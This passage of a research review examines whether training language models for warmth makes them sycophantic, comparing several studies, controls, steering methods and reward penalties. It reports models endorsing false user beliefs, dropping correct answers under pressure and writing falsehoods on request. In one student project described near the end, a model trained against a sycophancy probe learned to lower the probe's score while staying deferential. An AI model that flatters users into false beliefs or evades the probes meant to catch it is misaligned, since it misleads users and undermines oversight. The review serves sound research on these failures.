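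Shi and colleagues built a larger ShareGPT dataset of 15,870 conversations in three versions. They kept the original replies in the first and rewrote them using the Oxford team's instructions for warmth in the second. The third used what they call adaptive tone: direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when correcting users, professional for medical, legal and safety matters, and warm only for emotional or personal messages.

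They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. Averaging their results across the three models gives these changes from the original models, in percentage points.

| Test | Original tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7 | −6 | −5 |
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 | −8 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| MASK | −3 | +5 | +20 |

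Training on warm replies lowered scores on the three knowledge tests no more than training on the original replies did. On mathematics, Llama lost 14 points after training on the original replies and gained 2 after training on the warm ones. Scores on MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, varied erratically. Training on the original replies raised Qwen3's score by 32 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 26, so the averages in the last row mean little.

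The warm training made replies more empathic. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates replies to mental health questions from 1 to 5, scores rose by 0.81 in Llama, 0.94 in DeepSeek and 0.05 in Qwen3. Adaptive tone, which limits warmth to certain topics, lowered empathy scores in all three models, even though the questions were about mental health.

Shi and colleagues also criticise the Oxford team's warmth score. They had people rate replies for empathy one at a time, then paired replies to the same question. When the two were of similar length, the reply that people rated higher also had the higher warmth score only 51% of the time. When one reply was short and neutral, the more empathic reply scored higher just 12% of the time, apparently because short texts tend to get higher scores. The score was designed to measure warmth, which is broader than empathy, and the Oxford team's human ratings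 suggest that their warm models probably were warmer. But the score would be a poor guide to how well a model comforts people.

### A sycophancy test with no room to fall

Shi and colleagues' control provides little evidence about agreement, because their models agreed with the user almost every time before any fine-tuning. They used 900 multiple-choice questions about philosophy, politics and language research in which the user first states an opinion. Before fine-tuning, Llama chose a different answer from the user's on 3.7% of them (about 33), and after warm fine-tuning it did so on 3.6%.

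This test could hardly detect an increase in agreement caused by warmth, because even a model that always sided with the user would score less than 4 points below the untrained Llama. In all nine models trained on ShareGPT, the share of independent answers was between 2.1% and 5.3%.

The questions also ask for opinions, so a model can choose the user's answer without endorsing a false claim. Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement with checkable errors, and their models had plenty of room to get worse. So the two papers do not conflict about agreement.

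### Training on material closer to the tests

For a second experiment, Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples from ten datasets, several of which also supplied test questions. GPT-4o wrote a uniformly warm reply and an adaptive reply to each prompt. This time, training on the warm replies changed scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by no more than 3 points in any model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between ShareGPT and the tests had caused most of the earlier loss of accuracy.

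This is plausible, but two other differences could have produced the same result. Training used under a third as many examples, so it made about 150 updates to the weights instead of about 500. Fewer updates should cause less forgetting, whatever the text contains. The models were also trained on questions from the same sources as the tests, which could have offset a real loss of accuracy from warmth. The experiment had no version with a neutral tone, which is the control that Shi and colleagues had asked for.

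It does allow a clean comparison between uniformly warm and adaptive replies, since both sets answered the same prompts. The clearest difference was on MASK, which pressures a model to state something false, for example by asking for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. The test then checks whether the reply contradicts what the model otherwise appears to believe. The table gives the percentage of honest replies.

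| Model | Before training | Uniformly warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

In all three models, training for uniform warmth produced lower scores than training for adaptive tone, and lower scores than no training. Distribution shift cannot easily explain the gap between the two kinds of training, because both used the same prompts and amount of training. The paper's own data therefore suggest that tone matters for honesty. The gap in DeepSeek is only about nine of the 125 items and could be due to chance, but the gaps in Llama and Qwen3 are too large for that.

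GPT-4o wrote the two sets of replies separately, so they may differ in content as well as tone. About 15% of the prompts concerned sycophancy, and the firm replies to them may have taught the models to contradict people. MASK also measures whether a model will write falsehoods on request, which is deference but not agreement with a belief.

On the opinion questions, adaptive training raised the share of independent answers from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama and from 6.4% to 7.9% in Qwen3, while uniform warmth training left both shares unchanged. In DeepSeek, both kinds of training raised the share from 4.3% to 5.6%. All three models still sided with the user more than 90% of the time.

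### Warmth from prompts and from rewards

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so forgetting cannot explain a loss of accuracy caused by a prompt. Shi and colleagues' own prompt experiments are therefore some of the best evidence against the view that distribution shift explains all of the lost accuracy.

They gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B eight different system prompts and ran each model on 11 sets of tests. As the prompts became more empathetic, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 86.1%, and the Oxford team's warmth prompt lowered it to 84.6%. That prompt also reduced the model's TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%, although the scoring required an exact match and may have marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded differently.

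The Oxford prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long instructions helped it organise its working. The prompt also made the model warmer, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 74.3% to 57.9%, and its accuracy on a test of medical reasoning halved, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Shi and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between tone and task.

One prompt, which told the model to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate, improved both empathy and independence. In Llama, the share of independent answers rose from 3.7% to 22.8%, and the empathy score rose from 3.47 to 3.78. GPT-4o-mini improved on both measures, but by less. The comparison makes the prompt look more effective than it was, because the baseline prompt had forbidden emotional language and almost any other instruction would have raised the empathy score.

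Newer models can also fail to validate feelings. *FIGS* (2026) scores these failures separately from sycophancy in eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A prompt that stressed accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but it also caused more failures to validate feelings.

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies and training favours those with the highest reward. They used Qwen2.5-7B and 3,000 prompts in which people described emotional situations. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 5 on whether it had understood the user's feelings, expressed warmth well and met the user's unspoken need. After rescaling the three scores, they combined them using the harmonic mean:

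reward = 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A low score on any one part pulls this mean down sharply, so the model could not earn a high reward through warm language alone. Smaller terms in the reward discouraged very long replies and favoured clarity, objectivity and accuracy. However, the judge had no reference answers to check the facts against.

The empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points, independence on the opinion questions fell from 3.6% to 3.1%, and most other scores changed little. This was a single run on one model, with no comparison model trained on the same prompts without the empathy reward. The losses could therefore be due to distribution shift, which is the same objection that Shi and colleagues raise against the Oxford study.

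### Facts asked in distress

Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest accuracy losses when users were sad, so a fair reply has to test emotional messages. Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to do this. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their test sets and added a sentence expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after each question. This produced eight emotional versions of each question, or 13,312 in all. One problem about typing speed, for example, ends with the user feeling "lost in a dark void".

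Shi and colleagues tested three versions of Llama and DeepSeek: untrained, warm-trained and adaptive-trained, with both kinds of training using the 4,803 examples. Emotional wording raised honesty on MASK in all six models, by 5 to 24 points. It lowered accuracy on medical reasoning in five of the six, with the largest drop in the untrained Llama, from 43% to 29%. They suggest that emotion can put a model into a more careful mode.

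The untrained Llama's results may have a simpler explanation, because they depended on where the emotional sentence appeared. When it came before the question, honesty and medical accuracy each changed by only 1 point. When it came after, honesty rose by 24 points and medical accuracy fell by 26. The model may have responded to the distress instead of doing the task, which would stop it from writing a false article or answering a medical question. It did sometimes refer people with medical questions to crisis support.

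Llama trained for warmth scored only 1 to 4 points below the original model on the emotional versions of TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. In the Oxford experiments, the warm version of the same model lost 13 points when users were sad. These results do conflict, although the experiments used different training data and EMOFACT averages over four emotions.

### Why the two controls disagree

If training on ShareGPT itself reduces accuracy, the Oxford team's cold models should have become less accurate too, but they mostly did not. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the difference in results.

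| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Same chats, rewritten as cold | Same chats, original replies |
| **Result** | Little or no loss | About as much loss as warm training |
| **Models with the control** | Qwen-32B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8B |
| **Training data** | 1,617 conversations, used twice | 15,870 conversations, used once |
| **Learning rate (open models)** | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
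| **Answers on factual tests** | Free text | Multiple choice or exact match |

Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations in total as the Oxford experiment used, and at twice the learning rate. Small models may also be easier to damage. Forgetting could therefore have been substantial in their experiment and slight in the Oxford one, in which case both controls would give correct results for their own models.

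Distribution shift that affects warm and cold training equally cannot explain a difference between them. On plain questions in the preprint, the cold Llama-70B was 11.9 points more accurate than the warm one, and the cold Qwen 8.5 points, so tone evidently mattered in these models. But cold replies are short and factual, like the answers the tests require, so the cold tone may have improved accuracy while training on the chats themselves reduced it somewhat.

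If warm and cold rewriting moved accuracy equally far in opposite directions from the original tone, 4.2 points of Qwen's 9.7-point loss would come from warmth and 5.5 from training on the chats. In Llama-70B, warmth would lower accuracy by 6.0 points and training on the chats would raise it by 1.2. The assumption is arbitrary, but the calculation shows that a neutral control could more than halve the estimated loss from warmth in one model and increase it in another.

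The original replies aren't a perfect neutral control either. ChatGPT wrote them in 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4o rewrote them to make the warm versions. If GPT-4o also corrected some mistakes or explained things more clearly, those improvements could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth.

The two teams also tested accuracy under different conditions. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both trained. In the Oxford preprint, its warm version lost 0.25 points on plain questions, 5.2 when the user stated a false belief, and 13.0 when the user was sad. Shi and colleagues tested their ShareGPT models on plain factual questions, where the Oxford team had found almost no loss for Llama-3.1-8B. They also used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and most of the Oxford team's warm models had kept their scores on a multiple-choice exam.

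A fairly simple experiment would settle most of this dispute. A researcher would train the Oxford team's five models on the original replies from the same 1,617 conversations, then ask them the same free-text questions, including those from sad users with false beliefs. Neither team has done this. So far, the evidence supports the claim that training for warmth reduces accuracy in at least some larger models, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Shi and colleagues have shown that ordinary forgetting can cause losses of a similar size in small models, but they have not shown that training for warmth leaves agreement unchanged.

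### What error rates cannot reveal about the inside of a model

Suppose that warmth fine-tuning makes a model tell the mother that the vaccine caused her son's autism. At least three different internal changes could produce that reply:

1. **A shared direction.** The model represents warmth and agreement along overlapping directions, so strengthening one strengthens the other.
2. **Two directions trained together.** The directions are separate, but the warm training replies were also slightly more deferential, so training strengthened both.
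3. **Weaker knowledge.** Training made the model less sure of the facts about vaccines, so the mother's suggestion had more influence.

All three would raise the error rate in the same way, so a higher error rate would not distinguish between them. Finding no loss of accuracy would be just as ambiguous, because training can separate behaviours whose directions overlapped at the start.

Probes could distinguish the third explanation from the other two. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes this kind of check on 30 models, each fine-tuned to adopt a persona. In each persona model, a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the neutral model's probe, so fine-tuning had barely changed the direction for truth. A researcher could apply such a probe to a warm model as it endorses the mother's claim. If the probe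 still classifies the claim as false, the model has kept the knowledge and is agreeing anyway, much as Pandey found that models can detect a user's error without correcting it.

A researcher could distinguish the first two explanations by using balanced examples to measure the overlap between the warmth and agreement directions before training, then measuring how far training moves the activations along each. Cheung and Yang (2026) made a related measurement in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* while testing training data that pairs warmth with resistance, but they compared warmth to compliance with harmful requests. Nobody has published the equivalent measurement for agreement with false beliefs in either team's warm models.

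## Ways to train warmth without agreement

The Oxford team suggested that a model might learn to link warmth with agreement from human writing or from the ratings people give its replies. It might also learn the link from the example conversations that developers train it to imitate. If researchers knew which of these created the link, developers would know which data to change.

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another model picked the better one.

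### How ratings can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model agree with more false claims. Developers first fit a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score any reply. They then train the chat model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

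old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a model can answer the mother only by agreeing or by correcting her, and agreement scores higher by g. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βg). A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterward if βg = 1, and 8% if βg = −1. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to 2.7% with βg = 1, so training does the least damage where the model already corrected the user almost every time.

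The gap g depends only on comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Under the usual statistical model of ratings, g is positive when the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing reply are positive, so it can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most comparisons. For example, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and training favours correction.

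Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They had the models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, false agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

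Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because those replies feel supportive or spare the user embarrassment, which would tie warmth to agreement. Raters might also share the user's misconception. The experiments did not measure warmth, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The smallest change that stops false agreement from rising is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In the example above, the penalty would equal g. It would not change the scores of replies that correct the claim, so if raters prefer warm corrections to cold ones, training would still favour the warm ones just as much. But this works only if the program that detects agreement does not also react to kind language. Shapira and colleagues proved the result mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty.

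### What happens at each stage of training

A few developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can measure behaviour after each training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) does this for three open model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. It is the only study discussed here that tracks both emotional validation and agreement through training.

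On the ELEPHANT benchmark, validation rose sharply at instruction tuning in every model family tested. Acceptance of the user's framing was already high in the base models and changed little in most families. This suggests that the two behaviours have different origins and might be trained separately.

The evidence has two weaknesses. ELEPHANT's definition of validation includes some agreement, and a base model may accept a premise only because it is continuing the prompt. Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent replies, but a model with no tendency to defer to people can still accept a premise in a coherent reply.

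They also computed a sycophancy direction from multiple-choice opinion questions and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. The contrasting answers used to compute the direction differed only in the answer letter, so friendly wording could not have directly influenced it. Cheerful text and agreement may therefore already be linked inside these models, although the high-scoring datasets also shared other features, such as descriptions of named people.

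Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of agreement itself. After instruction tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo 3. When the researchers challenged its correct answers to factual questions, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training.

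The tests probably explain much of this difference. Blank and colleagues asked for bare answers and used short challenges such as "Are you sure?" Yang and colleagues used longer replies about mathematics and medicine, with rebuttals that grew more forceful and eventually cited sources. On their test, OLMo 3 already abandoned 60.5% of its correct answers after instruction tuning, and preference training raised this to 63.8%.

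*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours that develop at different stages of training. The study tested 13 model versions from five families. Every base model shifted towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Dropping an answer after an objection that gave no reasons was uncommon in base models but appeared in every version with later training. In Tülu 3, the instruction-tuned version gave in most, and preference training reduced this.

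Their method also shows why counting changed answers can mislead. A user's claim changes the model's answer only if it shifts the log-odds by more than the initial lead of the model's own answer over the user's. A shift of 3 overturns a lead of 2 but not a lead of 5. Later training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so a model could change fewer answers without giving the user's claim less weight.

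*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five base models followed misleading cues less than 4% as often as their chat versions did. The fifth, Qwen2.5, followed them more often than its chat version. The paper compared total numbers of changed answers, so a base model that got fewer of the neutral questions right also had fewer correct answers that a cue could change. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yao and colleagues, who found that chat versions changed fewer answers than base models when the question itself contained a claim.

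A model can have a direction for a trait long before it displays the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found directions for traits such as sycophancy within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and those directions could still steer the finished model. Instruction tuning may therefore connect warmth to directions that already exist. If so, the example replies used in instruction tuning are a sensible place to start separating warmth from agreement.

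### Why the data need all four kinds of reply

Suppose people rate 1,000 replies to users with false beliefs, marking every warm reply as good and every cold one as bad. The table gives two invented datasets.

| Reply | Usual data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, agrees | 480 | 250 |
| Warm, corrects | 20 | 250 |
| Cold, agrees | 20 | 250 |
| Cold, corrects | 480 | 250 |

The rule "warm replies are good" fits all 1,000 ratings in both datasets. The rule "agreeing replies are good" fits 960 ratings in the usual data but only 500 in the balanced data. Only 40 replies in the usual data therefore distinguish the two rules. If raters make mistakes 5% of the time, the data will contain about 50 errors, enough to obscure the difference. If the two middle rows were empty, a learner could not work out which trait was being rewarded, however much data it had.

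In the usual data, warmth and agreement have a correlation of 0.92. In an ordinary regression, this multiplies the variance of their estimated separate effects by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.92²), so the regression would need about 6.5 times as many replies to be as precise as it would be with balanced data. A neural network doesn't perform this regression, but the data still gives it little information for separating the two, and it may learn whichever rule is easier.

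Balancing the replies removes the ambiguity, but the ratings must also reward the right behaviour. In preference training, a developer can choose pairs of replies that differ in only one trait. Preferring a warm correction to a cold one teaches warmth, and preferring it to a warm agreement teaches correction. Preferring a warm correction to a cold agreement is less useful because either trait could explain the preference.

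Instruction tuning is harder to use here because the model imitates every example, so the examples should not include false agreement. The developer can instead vary whether the user's belief is true. Warm and cold replies would both agree with true claims and correct false ones, so agreement would depend on the facts rather than the tone. The adaptive-tone training described earlier does not fully do this. It makes corrections firm and reserves warmth for emotional messages, so the model may see few of the warm corrections it needs to learn from.

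Balanced content might still not be enough. The preference data that Blank and colleagues studied contained almost no visible sycophancy. About 6% of both the preferred and the rejected replies agreed with the user's stance. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time.

The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the replies. In half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred replies and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training OLMo 3 on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected labels were swapped. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs from the full dataset did not reduce sycophancy, so the signal that encourages it seems to be spread thinly across the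 data.

A developer filling the four cells should therefore use the same model to write all four kinds of reply. If a sycophantic model wrote the warm replies and a stubborn one wrote the cold replies, training could still link warmth to agreement even if each cell held the same number of replies.

### Disagreeable users and warm replies

Cheung and Yang changed the users in the training data as well as the replies. They reasoned that ordinary conversations don't require a model to be warm while maintaining its position, so they rewrote the users to be low in agreeableness, here meaning sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure. They kept the replies warm and aimed at calming the conversation.

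A pilot compared ten sets of conversations, each high or low in one of five personality traits. Low agreeableness gave the safest results in Llama-3.1-8B, so the main experiments used it. Because those experiments also reused that model and one of the pilot's tests, the results for the other three models are better evidence.

For the main comparison, GPT-4o rewrote the same collection of ShareGPT conversations in three ways:

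1. **Warm replies only.** The users stayed as they were, and the replies became warm in the same way as in the Oxford experiments.
2. **Disagreeable users only.** The original replies stayed as they were.
3. **Both.** The users became disagreeable, and the replies became warm and calming.

Each version had slightly over 3,000 examples. The table shows how much training changed the warmth score, the same kind of score the Oxford team used.

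| Model | Warm replies only | Disagreeable users only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.030 | +0.004 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.012 | −0.008 | +0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.028 | −0.004 | +0.013 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +0.008 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

Training on conversations rewritten to have both disagreeable users and warm replies made every model warmer, though Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much warmth as they did from warm replies alone. It also made all four models less likely to comply with harmful requests than before training. Changing only the users brought much of the safety benefit but little or no warmth, except in SmolLM3. This supports Cheung and Yang's view that the safety benefit comes from the disagreeable users and the warmth from the rewritten replies.

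The comparison doesn't include a model trained on warm, calming replies to the original users, so part of the benefit may come from the calming style rather than the disagreeable users. It also lacks a version that keeps both the original user messages and the original replies, the control that Shi and colleagues had asked for in the dispute over warmth and accuracy.

Cheung and Yang then computed two directions inside the models. They found a warmth direction by comparing replies to emotional messages with replies to flat ones, and a compliance direction by comparing two sets of harmful requests, those Llama had answered and those it had refused. The table gives the absolute value of the cosine between the two directions, averaged over the middle layers.

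| Model | Before training | Warm replies only | Both rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

In three of the four models, the overlap was lower with both rewrites than with warm replies alone. Cheung and Yang call this result exploratory, but the evidence may be even weaker than that suggests. The three differences are between 0.001 and 0.004, and random directions in models of this size would overlap by about 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Warm replies alone removed nearly all of Llama's overlap without the same safety benefit, so lower overlap is unlikely to explain why the combined method was safer.

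The experiments did not test whether the models endorsed false beliefs. A model that refuses to help with something dangerous might still tell the mother that the vaccine caused her son's autism. Training a model to calm angry users could even encourage agreement, because conceding a point is an easy way to end an argument. To adapt the method, a developer would need disagreeable users who insist on false claims, and replies that stay kind without conceding. Some disagreeable users should also be right, or the model might learn to contradict anyone who sounds annoyed.

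### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

A developer may not be able to remove every agreeing reply from the training data. Preventative steering limits how much of the unwanted trait the model learns from such data. It uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025.

A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a short written description of the trait. A language model uses the description to write instructions that bring out the trait, instructions that suppress it, and questions to ask under each set of instructions. Researchers then compute the direction from the two sets of replies, at the layer where it steers the model most strongly.

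Researchers can subtract such a vector while the finished model is answering, as in the earlier experiments on steering character. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. Because the vector pushes the model towards sycophancy, fine-tuning doesn't have to change the weights as much to reproduce sycophantic examples. The developer then removes the vector before deploying the model.

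Suppose the training replies show 10 units of sycophancy and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the model's sycophancy by 8 units. If the vector supplies 5 units during training, training has to add only 3 more through the weights, and the model will show 5 once the vector is removed. Real effects do not add up this neatly, but the example shows why a weak vector prevents only part of the change.

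*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method by fine-tuning three models on sycophantic data. Without steering, sycophancy rose to at least 89% on the paper's scale. With the strongest steering tested, it was 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B. The replies stayed coherent, and scores on the MMLU exam barely changed.

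Those scores did not show the side effects on safety. Steering Llama against sycophancy made it more vulnerable on one test of harmful requests and slightly less vulnerable on another. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while the other two tests showed no change or an improvement. A vector for hallucination, meaning invented facts, changed refusals far more than hallucination. Each result comes from a single run, but a developer can't assume that a vector affects only the trait it is named after.

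Tang and colleagues did not measure warmth, which the method might also reduce. If the sycophancy vector had a cosine of 0.6 with warmth, adding 5 units of sycophancy during training would also add about 3 units of warmth. The model would then learn less warmth from the examples and would lose the added 3 units when the developer removed the vector.

The usual extraction method makes overlap between warmth and agreement likely. Researchers might instruct the model to please the user in one set of replies and to put accuracy first in the other, which changes tone as well as agreement. It would be better to request warmth in both sets and vary only whether the model agrees with false claims.

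A related method, tested in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), uses a written instruction instead of a vector. The instruction asks for the unwanted trait during training and is left out afterwards. This did not significantly change scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Harmful replies rose slightly, possibly by chance. A developer could train on warm replies with the instruction "Agree with whatever the user believes", then remove the instruction and see whether the warmth remains.

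*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares methods of this kind, including preventative steering, by plotting how strongly the finished model shows a wanted trait and an unwanted one. Plotting warmth against false agreement in the same way would show whether any of these methods can separate the two.

### Penalties based on a probe

Developers can also penalise sycophancy during preference training. An early version of this idea appears in Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to detect sycophancy from the activations of a reward model as it read a reply, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

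new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

The researchers set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. For each of 300 poems, a language model wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback, and they kept the one with the highest reward. They repeated this with users who said they liked the poem and users who said they disliked it. Choosing from more replies made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely under the new one.

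This test measures how positive the feedback is, which is closer to praise than to factual agreement. It therefore can't show whether the penalty would stop a model from endorsing false beliefs, or whether the penalty would also suppress legitimate warmth. Papadatos and Freedman also used the new reward only to choose among replies the language model had already written, not to train it, so the model had no opportunity to learn how to evade the probe.

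A student project at Stanford University suggests that evasion is a real risk. The project trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions where the user stated a wrong answer, rewarding correct answers and penalizing replies according to how deferential another language model judged them to be. Over two runs, the judge's deference score fell by 4 and 7 points out of 100, but activity inside the trained model along a sycophancy persona vector rose slightly.

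When the student added that internal measure to the penalty, the measure dropped by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's score hardly changed. The model seems to have learned to write text that scored low on the vector without becoming noticeably less deferential. This was one run on one model, and the judge may have missed an improvement. But it shows why developers should keep at least one measure of agreement out of the training reward, since a low score on a probe is no longer good evidence of honesty once the model has been trained against it.

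A penalty on agreement could also teach the model to say nothing about the user's belief. The reply to the mother that offers four kind sentences and never mentions the vaccine would receive the full reward for warmth and no penalty for agreement. To prevent this, the reward would have to include credit for correcting the belief. Human readers would also need to check that the correction was clear, since a model could otherwise earn that credit with a remark so gentle that the mother missed it.

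### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

It would be easy to train a model never to change its mind, but the model wouldn't be very useful. If it wrongly tells a dog owner that grapes are safe for dogs and he quotes a veterinary guideline, it should accept the correction. Ma and colleagues found that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence rely on many of the same components. They also tested the effects of training that targets one or both.

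In one study, researchers trained four models with direct preference optimisation on three kinds of data. The first taught the model to keep correct answers under pressure, the second taught it to correct wrong answers when given evidence, and the third combined the two. Training on the first kind made three of the models yield less to pressure on all four test sets, but in nine of those twelve pairings of model and test set, it also made the model worse at using evidence.

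The largest loss was in Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking test. The model yielded to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 49 to 54 points less often when given evidence. Training on evidence alone could do the opposite. On mathematics questions, the same model then corrected up to 15 points more of its mistakes but yielded to pressure 12 points more often.

The trade-off is common but not inevitable. Combining the data helped, although it failed to improve both behaviours in seven of 16 combinations of model and test. On questions about people and places, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 47 points and raised its use of evidence by 14 to 20 points.

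The source of the evidence mattered even before training. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 61% of its mistakes when it received a reference note, but only 54% when the user presented the same note as their own view. The other three models showed the same pattern. Training a model to be wary of users could widen this gap, since people often present evidence in their own words.

Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviours by steering. They subtracted each direction's overlap with the other, as in the two-dimensional example earlier, and tested 36 settings on TruthfulQA. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not rise and the model used evidence more often. Subtracting the overlap increased the number of selective settings from five to ten, but the gains were modest and depended on the model.

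None of these experiments measured warmth. A training set for warm honesty would still need examples of distressed users who present good evidence that the model is wrong. Otherwise the model might learn to treat every emotional objection as pressure, and respond to a justified complaint by offering sympathy while repeating its mistake.

### Will the behaviour carry over to new situations?

A model that keeps warmth and agreement apart on its training examples may not do so elsewhere. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt to reduce sycophancy by fine-tuning models on questions about language research, with answers that did not depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on questions of that kind but did not fall on questions about philosophy or politics. Training on opinion questions could similarly fail to carry over to a conversation with a frightened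 parent.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested character training on older Claude models. Training the models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated their own misbehaviour on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits.

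Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of some training material carried over and others did not, while Lindsey describes what usually happens.

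The results of the two Anthropic publications suggest training warmth with examples that explain why comfort and agreement are different, though neither publication is about separating the two. For example, a model could practise advising a friend of the mother on how to be kind to her without confirming that the vaccine was to blame. Nobody has tested whether this would work better than warm corrections alone.

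The test situations would need to differ from the training data in more than wording. If the training covered guilt about health, the researcher could test anger about money, grief after an accident, and conversations in which the user returns to the same false belief over many turns. The scoring could follow the plan for a validation version of the Cincinnati experiment. The control would be a model trained on neutral replies to the same conversations.
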